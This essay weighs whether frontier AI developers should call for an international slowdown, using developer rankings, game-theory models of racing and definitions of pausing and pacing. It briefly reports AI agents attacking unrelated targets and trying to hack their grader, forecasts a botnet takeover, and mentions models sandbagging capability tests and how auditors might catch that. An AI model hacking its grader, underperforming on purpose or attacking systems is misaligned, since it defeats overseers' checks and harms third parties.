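# Should AI developers call for an international slowdown, and what lies between stopping and racing ahead?

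## The choice facing a company that thinks its own product may be dangerous

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a handful exist, and some of the people who run them say publicly that the technology is dangerous and advancing too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Their companies have kept building, which leaves open what such a company should do, and in particular whether it should call for an international slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

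### Who the developers are, and how close together

At the end of 2026, three American companies lead, with very little between them: Google, which makes Gemini, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT. In early November, Google's best model scored 60 and Anthropic's 59 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, with OpenAI's third and Meta's eighth (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). On the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Epoch AI also compiles from many tests, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were level at about 174 in late November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*).

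Rankings depend on the test. In early November, Meta's model was third on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The OpenAI model that ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index was 36th on Arena.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek follow some way behind, though it is hard to say how far. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the index, where Google scored 60. On Arena, the best Chinese model stood 22nd in the week to 22 November, 39 points below the leader, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56 votes in 100. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

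Time is a better unit than percentages of this kind, which mean little because each depends on how somebody chose to build the scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best downloadable models' scores on a scale that stays fixed over the years and looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average lag between open and closed models as about four months, and its own estimate, based on the length of task that models can complete, as 4.4 months. So the Chinese developers are probably three or four months behind, counting only models that the public can use. The true gap may be larger, since the leaders hold stronger models in private.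 Parekh describes an unreleased OpenAI model that already beats the company's best public one on OpenAI's internal measure.

### What these companies make, and what could go wrong with it

A language model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, the model guesses the next word, and the computer shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts text well, which turns out to require much of what people would call knowledge and skill. In later stages, developers reward the model for following instructions and completing tasks.

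Developers learn how a model behaves by testing it, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line, and they are often surprised. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's record of how well its successive models predict text. According to Parekh's account of that record, new abilities appeared as the predictions improved, and no one knew beforehand when they would come.

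The main input is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips running for months in data centres. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how capable it becomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) counts more than a decade of evidence for them. Scaling laws explain why AI companies commit so much money to compute. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion.

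The two main dangers are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer systems or building a biological weapon. Misalignment is when the AI itself pursues aims its makers did not intend. A developer can reduce misuse by refusing certain requests and screening customers, but those precautions don't prevent a model from misbehaving when no one has asked it to.

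A case of misalignment from 2026 did much to change Amodei's mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His claim deserves some discount because it is a forecast and because it concerns a competitor's failure, though he adds that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

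Both dangers grow if AI systems begin recursive self-improvement, designing and training their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, explains that although today's models rarely misbehave, a model that builds the next one may pass on its faults. Those faults could become more common with each generation, while people understand the systems less and less. Favaro and Clark also say that models that are sound enough might solve safety problems that have defeated humans, or might themselves decide to halt.

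They do not think the process has fully begun, or that it has to. They think progress could stall for lack of chips, electricity or a necessary idea, but they consider this unlikely. By September Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because he uses the term for the current situation, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building AI and people still direct it. OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

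### Stopping, proceeding, and a third course

If the people running a company believe all this about their own product, they can stop developing it. The company then no longer adds to the danger, but its rivals are still there. Favaro and Clark write that one developer could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change who is in the lead. The November scores offer limited support for this. Google and OpenAI were level with Anthropic or within a few points of it, so the best publicly available AI would hardly be worse if Anthropic closed tomorrow. If the company that stops was more careful than the rest, the average level of care in the industry also falls.

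The company can also proceed, but the closeness of its rivals counts against this choice too. If they could do the work almost as soon, the world would lose little by the company's absence, while its presence brings in more money and talent and puts more pressure on everyone else to hurry. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He justifies staying by what he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own hiring, which gives no way to weigh the safety gained against the speed added.

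People usually argue about these two courses as if there were no others. In *The Third Alternative* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, gives a general reason to be suspicious of such choices. His example is parents who defend the Santa Claus story because it gives children a sense of wonder. Even if the story is better than nothing, he answers, it doesn't follow that it is the best way to provide that wonder, which a space launch or a science fiction novel might supply without the lie. Having two bad options is a reason to look for more. In his view, most people fail either before the search, because they never decide to look, or after it, because they won't accept what they found.

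The obvious option for an AI developer is to keep building under self-imposed limits while publicly seeking limits that bind everyone. Anthropic is the clearest case. It has begun to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants legislation requiring all frontier developers to wait longer, 60 to 90 days. Either measure is weak alone, because a company that restrains itself without common rules loses ground to less restrained rivals, and asking for rules without showing restraint gives nobody a reason to believe it.

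Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that his alternatives don't exclude one another, since parents can tell the Santa story and also take the children to the launch. Similarly, the third course for a developer is the second course with additions. If the additions shrink to what the company would have done anyway, the company is just following the second course under a respectable name.

Yudkowsky's essay itself warns that people looking for a policy that helps others tend to keep looking as long as the answers require sacrifices from them, and to stop as soon as they find one that is both defensible and convenient. The sign to watch for is that a policy's defenders compare it only with doing nothing. Amodei's stated case for founding Anthropic makes this kind of comparison, arguing that the company could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. That may well be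 true, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's present course is better than the alternatives, such as staying a few months behind the leaders or waiting much longer between models.

David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said that the company wanted people to discuss an option it had no plan to take. Both remarks appear in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic issued its June statement days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion.

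The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that whoever has the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be free to (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition. This seems wrong, because the company in second place could use the best model to overtake the leader. The proposal still has some merit as a test of the leader's sincerity, and Anthropic's 14-day wait falls far short of meeting it.

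Anthropic's six-week delay is more than a gesture, since it is nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December. Marcus also made his prediction before the delay happened. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not see the limits as a serious sacrifice, though one morning's trading proves little.

### Three questions that people run together

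Arguments about an AI slowdown go wrong because people answer different questions. One person asks whether a slowdown would be good, another replies that China would never agree, and a third says the companies are hypocrites.

Whether a slowdown would be good depends on what people would do with the time and what they would give up for it, so the answer can change from year to year. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Howard thinks a slowdown would be a mistake even now, and would rather spread the technology as widely as possible.

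Whether a slowdown is achievable is a separate question from whether it is worthwhile, and depends on how others behave. Favaro and Clark say that several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They add that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks the task could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

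Whether a developer should call for a slowdown depends on who is speaking and what effect the call would have. Even if a slowdown would be good, a call from an interested party may persuade nobody, or may make a good idea look like a sales pitch. Karpf, for example, accepts that the commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he wants regulation, but he objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide the rules. On the other hand, what governments and rivals are willing to do depends partly on what they hear from the people who build the technology, so even a company that puts the odds of agreement at one in ten might reasonably ask.

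## When competition between developers is a race

How a developer responds when others slow down depends on what it would gain by speeding ahead. People in the AI industry usually describe the situation as a race, and they use the word to mean at least two things.

### What makes competition a race

Competition between developers is a race when each goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if it could rely on rivals to hold back. Suppose Google knew that Anthropic and OpenAI would build nothing new for a year. Google is racing now if it would respond by slowing down and testing more, but only competing if it would carry on at the same speed because customers want better models.

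Competitors can want a truce without being in a race. Two airlines in a price war would both like to agree to raise fares, but their passengers would pay more. A pact between AI developers could be the same kind of cartel. The argument for treating such a pact differently is that an AI disaster would also hurt people who have no stake in the companies.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) offer a way to measure how much further companies go because of rivalry. In their model, two companies advance until they choose to stop, and each step adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. They compare where a company would stop if its rival had never started with the furthest point that two level rivals would reach. In one worked example, those points are 0.511 and 0.588 on a scale of technology, so rivalry adds at most 15 percent. The inputs are invented, and other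 inputs give wider gaps. Still, a company that cares only about profit would take considerable risk even without a competitor, and ending the race would not remove that risk.

### Two games with one name

In this example, two developers can each slow down or race. The numbers are what one developer gets, and higher is better. The bottom two rows are alternatives that differ only in what a developer gets by racing while the other slows down.

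| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if a lead is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if a lead is worth little | 3 | 2 |

If a developer gets 5 by racing alone, racing is its better choice whatever the other developer does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other slows, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow don't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

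If racing alone gives 3, the developers are in an assurance game, where each wants to do whatever the other does. Let p be the chance that the other slows. Slowing then gives 4p + (1 − p) on average, which is 1 + 3p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Slowing is better when p is above one half. This threshold depends on how bad it is to slow alone. If slowing alone gave 0 instead of 1, p would have to exceed two thirds.

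Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* supports its headline with the usual reasoning that everyone may be safer slowing down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. Both statements are also true of an assurance game. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would still want to press on even if all its rivals had stopped. People who talk about the AI race seldom say whether they think developers would.

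Inspections can change the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two developers agree to slow down, and one caught racing in secret loses 4 from its payoff. If its rival slows down, a developer gets 4 by slowing down too and an average of 5 − 4d by racing in secret, where d is the chance of being caught. Slowing down is then the better choice whenever d is above one quarter, so inspectors could deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

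If the only penalty were the rival's return to racing, a caught cheat's payoff would fall from 5 to 2, and the threshold would be one third. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets nearly the same threshold from a fuller model of two countries. Racing alone is worth 3.2 to each, a joint pause 2.5, a joint race 1.0 and pausing alone 0.6. A country caught in time drops from 3.2 to 1.0, so a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind these payoffs. At this threshold, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success, so the threshold offers little reassurance if a single success could be ruinous.

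This sort of penalty also doesn't get anyone to slow down in the first place. If both developers are already racing, neither can punish the other by ending its own restraint, and racing (2) still beats slowing alone (1). Gan likewise finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. With a penalty of 4 and a detection rate of one half, racing alone gives exactly 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, where each developer still has to trust the other to slow down.

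An outside authority could do more. If a government penalised every developer it caught racing, even when all of them raced, a developer racing against another racer would get 2 − 4d. Once d exceeds one quarter, that is less than the 1 it would get by slowing, so slowing would be better whatever the others did.

### Hockey helmets and the smallest useful agreement

With more than two players, a group can want a rule that none of its members will follow alone. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with what ice hockey players told Newsweek after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. According to the Taipei Times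 (2005), players almost always favoured such a rule in secret ballots.

The players gave different reasons for not wearing helmets, and how long a rule would be needed depends on the reason. Some feared ridicule, which would fade once most players wore helmets. For them, a rule would only have to last long enough to start the habit, as in an assurance game. Others thought that a helmet made them play worse. They would always be tempted to take it off to gain an edge over helmeted opponents, so the league would have to enforce the rule permanently, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

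Schelling also asked how many players have to join before restraint is worthwhile. He called this number k, the size of the smallest group whose members do better by holding back together than if nobody held back, even though everyone outside the group carries on and does better still. Sometimes every player has to join. He used whaling as an example of how outsiders can spoil an agreement. If enough ships hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the other ships, however many of them hold back.

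For AI, k probably depends on how long the slowdown is meant to last. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI might all gain from a joint delay of a few weeks even if nobody else took part, because the Chinese developers are probably a few months behind. For a year-long slowdown, the group would also have to include the Chinese developers and Meta.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

A choice between two options leaves out how much care each developer takes and what developers know about one another. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random ability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest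 score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution takes a few lines when no team knows any team's ability, even its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

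- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
- It also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. That is one case in n, so the cost is ε/n.

The two balance when s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Extra teams add danger because each team is then less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates, while the reward for cutting a corner stays the same.

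When every developer knows the others' abilities, the leader's level of safety, s, depends on Δ, its lead in ability over the runner-up. The leader has to cut precautions until the runner-up would rather lose than cut even more, which happens at s = Δ/e. The smaller the lead, the fewer precautions the leader can take and still win.

When μ = 2, differences in ability can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

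| Teams and hostility | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger usually rises when teams know more about their own or each other's abilities. But when ability matters little and hostility is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's abilities than only their own. When ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

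In this model, hostility (e) depends only on the relative sizes of the three values, so it also falls when teams come to fear disaster more. A team that thinks a disaster is a thousand times worse than losing has an e close to zero, however much it dislikes its rivals. Convincing developers of the danger therefore lowers e, just as making them friendlier to each other does.

Taken literally, the public-knowledge case implies that nearly tied leaders with any real hostility between them take almost no precautions. Google and Anthropic are nearly tied, yet Anthropic, at least, has delayed its next model. So at least one assumption must be wrong in their case. The doubtful assumptions are that the team with the highest score is certain to win, that each team chooses once and can't respond to what it sees, and that there is only one prize.

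### What later models change

Much of the result about knowledge no longer holds if the team with the best score isn't certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier set-up, with two states as the teams, but adds luck. A better score improves a state's odds of winning, and the paper uses "decisiveness" for how much it improves them. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than private. The paper mentions the American atomic bomb project, which continued partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

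Letting the companies watch and respond to each other makes a bigger difference. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each company sees at once when the other has stopped. At some level of technology, the danger is so great that a company would stop even if its rival had already stopped and it could continue alone. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the companies never go past that point in equilibrium. But if the companies learn of a stop too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

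Faster news about whether a rival has stopped isn't always better, though. In a version of the same model, each company fears that its rival is a type that never stops. In one example, the danger is so extreme that both may stop together even if each sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to. Speeding up the news at first prevents this, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. The news has to become about four times faster again before stopping first becomes the better choice. The numbers are illustrative, but the temptation to wait for proof seems realistic.

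*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again at will. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is small compared with the profit from moving faster, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the danger is large, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, both are, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the assurance game.

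In one of their examples from the middle range, a company with a small lead can either race at once or slow to a safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival will then race regardless, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, while racing at once earns 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising company racing. If the rival would join it at the safe pace, slowing is the better choice. Neither company in this model cares about anyone else's losses, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they did.

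Unreleased models make this restraint harder. A company that can develop a model in private before its rival sees it can build a lead that the rival can't undo. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint breaks down once this delay exceeds a certain length. So a company that wants a slowdown has a selfish reason to let outsiders see its unreleased models. The advice in 2013 was nearly the opposite, but I think the newer theoretical models deserve more weight here, since real developers watch and respond to each other.

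Governments can face either game too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it somewhat less bad, they may be in an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it. If they fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, both race, and this is most likely when neither is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* has no counterpart to the assurance game, because it derives a single equilibrium for each assumption about what the competitors know, and trust does not affect that equilibrium.

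The case for racing depends heavily on how much winning is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy a dangerous technology early, even though they expect this to leave them worse off, because coming second looks worse still. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first to build AI with human-level general ability would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and they conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Their argument amounts to changing the 5 in the payoff table to a 3.

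### Whether anyone is forced to race

Developers often speak as if the race left them no choice. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts this. She points out that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and that they are rich, clever and very good at getting their way. If the four talked and decided to pause together, she asks, would it really not happen? Couldn't they win over the others they needed, or work out how to check on each other? They would need China's leader too, but she sees no sign that he is beyond reason or that they have nothing he wants. She doesn't think the four are trying very hard.

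The usual objection to a slowdown is geopolitical. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. This is a good objection to a long American pause, but a weak one to Grace's proposal, which includes China. In a forum reply to *an easy coordination problem*, one reader suggested that Xi Jinping's power depends less on AI progress than the American executives' power does. Grace offers no evidence, however, that Xi would agree to a slowdown.

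The same reader thought that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold "borrowed" power, which they might lose if their companies stopped making progress. Another said that chief executives don't really control their companies. Investors have a lot to lose, since roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. An investor who would lose money in a joint slowdown may prefer that everybody race. If so, the 4 in the table is wrong for that investor, and better coordination won't help.

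New entrants limit what any small group can achieve. Grace's four don't run Meta, Moonshot or DeepSeek, and developers that publish their models' weights spread advanced abilities beyond any company's control. An agreement among the leaders would pause progress at the frontier only until another developer caught up. That might take only a few months, but even a short pause would have some value.

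Distrust among the four may be the hardest problem. One reader observed that Musk already made one deal with Altman, when they helped to found OpenAI, and is unlikely to want another. Another reader imagined that Anthropic considered a disaster almost certain if Musk's company won the race. Anthropic would then want to win even if its own AI had a 50 percent chance of going wrong. A developer who believed this would think it terrible to slow down alone, but could still want everyone to stop.

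These replies explain why an agreement would be hard to reach and keep. They don't show that the attempt is hopeless, much less that developers must avoid every week of delay. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Anthropic has accepted a delay of its own. Leading developers can evidently withstand short pauses, though nobody has tested a long one.

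### How to tell which game it is

We can't tell which game developers are in just from seeing them race, because they would race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game where each thought its rivals were less than 50% likely to hold back. A better test is how a developer responds once it has good reason to believe that its rivals have slowed. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it speeds up or quietly carries on, and probably isn't if it slows too.

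Developers' statements are weaker evidence. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if everyone else paused. Someone in an assurance game would say the same, but they gave up nothing by saying so. In Schelling's hockey example, Don Awrey saw fellow player Green's injury and declared that he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling remarked that television viewers in Boston knew he did not wear one.

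A better sign that a developer wants restraint is whether it will let outsiders inspect its own unreleased models. In an assurance game, a developer that wants restraint gains by proving that it is holding back, since the proof may persuade others to do the same. A developer that plans to cheat wants its competitors inspected but not itself. Willingness to accept penalties for breaking an agreement is a useful sign for the same reason.

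It would also help to know what a lead is worth. If a company six months ahead keeps its customers after rivals catch up, or can use its AI to pull further away, racing alone may well be worth 5. If rivals soon copy its methods and its customers leave, 3 is more plausible. Investors and companies have some of the figures needed to estimate what a lead is worth. But the value of racing also depends on how much danger the extra speed adds, and they can't say much about that.

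In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They tended to respond to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This suggests that restraint can spread, and that the developers in second and third place need the most persuading. But participants in a simple game are a poor stand-in for a company with billions of dollars at stake. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of states (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

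A developer that fears disaster may be willing to slow down once others do, but one that thinks the danger is slight would race regardless. If the unworried developer is close enough to the front to win, the worried ones may race too, even though they would have kept an agreement among themselves. The unworried developer would need to see stronger evidence of the danger or face a penalty large enough to make racing not worthwhile, because a promise that others will slow down would not change its mind.

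## What halting, pausing, slowing and pacing mean

Developers haven't yet agreed on what slowing down means, so they can't reassure one another that they have done it. "Pacing" is currently the most popular of the terms, but Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

A halt is a stop with no fixed end, which lasts until certain conditions hold. A pause is a temporary stop with a date or condition for restarting. Pacing means continuing development at a rate tied to progress in safety and oversight. All three are slowdowns because each deliberately reduces the rate of development. An option to pause consists of the tools and institutions that would make a joint pause possible, built before anyone decides to use them, so it isn't itself a slowdown.

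The line between a halt and a pause is blurry, because a pause until the next model is provably safe may last decades.

### How people talk past each other

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay he announced a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, and the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) linked to the essay under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Both use the word correctly, because Amodei was rejecting a stop to AI development in general and Anthropic paused only one activity at one company.

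"Pacing" is more ambiguous. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses it to mean controlling when companies develop AIs above a given level of capability, and its first option is a temporary pause. A politician who came out in favour of pacing could be endorsing either meaning. Leicht also separates pacing from safety law. A government could limit the speed of progress without setting safety standards, or set standards without limiting speed.

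People also confuse supporting the option to pause with supporting a pause. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Reece (2026), employees of several AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, told Canada's parliament that building an "off-switch" doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. By "off-switch" he meant the ability to stop, which a person can consistently want while opposing its use this year.

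Even the word "fast" means different things to different people. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) observes that people who oppose slowing down imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast" compared with what supporters of pacing expect. Some of these opponents might be content with the speed that the supporters want.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's original proposal to be slowing to 50 km/h, and thinks the driver should stop the car. He and Amodei understand each other but disagree about whether anyone can find a safe route while moving.

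### What a rule can restrict, and what carries on

Leicht sorts pacing rules into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a developer may make at a time. Each kind of rule needs a target, and whichever target is chosen will leave something else unrestricted.

| What the rule restricts | What carries on |
|---|---|
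| Size of training runs | Better algorithms, improvements made after training, chip purchases |
| Capability of models | Cheaper models at the permitted level, and research saved up for later |
| AI doing AI research | Research by people, and by whatever older models the rule allows |
| A company's internal use of a new model | Training of the next model, and outsiders' use of this one if it is public |
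| Public release | Training, internal use, and theft by outsiders |
| Chip production | Everything that existing chips can do, which grows as algorithms improve |

A cap on training runs still leaves developers many ways to make progress. They can improve a model after its main training by training it further on good examples, giving it tools, or having it reason longer before answering. They can also run many small experiments to find better methods for the next big run.

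One remedy is to cap all the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities, including experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that with a 15 percent cap from January 2027, the runaway phase of AI improving AI would start a year later. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or study safety. But the company might get customers to generate training data and send it back, so the AI Futures Project would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

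Capping capability targets the danger more directly, but it requires measuring what a model can do. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, a regulator may not learn that a company has exceeded the cap until the model exists. A company could also train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model on the tested skill and seeing whether its score jumps.

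Limiting which models can do AI research has less effect if the permitted models are nearly as good as the forbidden ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled the 60-day version of the waiting period that Amodei proposed. In their model, it delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by only about four months, because research continues with the previous AI in the meantime. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. Under either rule, the public could use a model before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of what usually happens now.

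Restricting all internal use would go further, but it would stop a company from using its best model to test for faults or improve its own security. Exceptions would allow that work, but the company could then pass off other uses as testing or security.

A limit on chip production would take longest to have an effect, since the chips already in data centres would keep running. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithms are much harder to restrain than compute. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape a restriction can do more. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

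### Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what he called a pause, though it is closer to a halt. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop all general improvement of AI beyond the state of the art, and stop developing the most useful new hardware and algorithms. Development would restart once it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and stop again before the risk grew. He thought these stops and small steps might last for decades.

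He worried that campaigners would ask for this and get something else. A government might ban large training runs while algorithms, chips and post-training methods kept improving. When the ban ended, or when developers found a method it didn't cover, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race more intense. The ban could end early if people decided its supporters had raised a false alarm. He also feared bans in only some countries, which would send researchers elsewhere, and rules so loose that only conscientious people obeyed them, which would leave the field to careless ones.

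One reader replied that stopping hardware for more than ten years would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and that the public wouldn't support it. If that reader is right, a partial pause is the most likely kind.

Karnofsky thought a partial pause through an American law against training runs above the current scale would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware or algorithms. He thought a pause through an executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. The two have much the same gaps, so his comparison seems to depend on whether the rule would last, and whether it would convince other countries that the threat was serious and so lead to better rules. He had little confidence in either judgement. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and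 had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### What a proposal has to specify

According to Dawn, Anthropic said in June that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it. A proposal also has to specify who must comply, how long the restrictions last and what research is still allowed.

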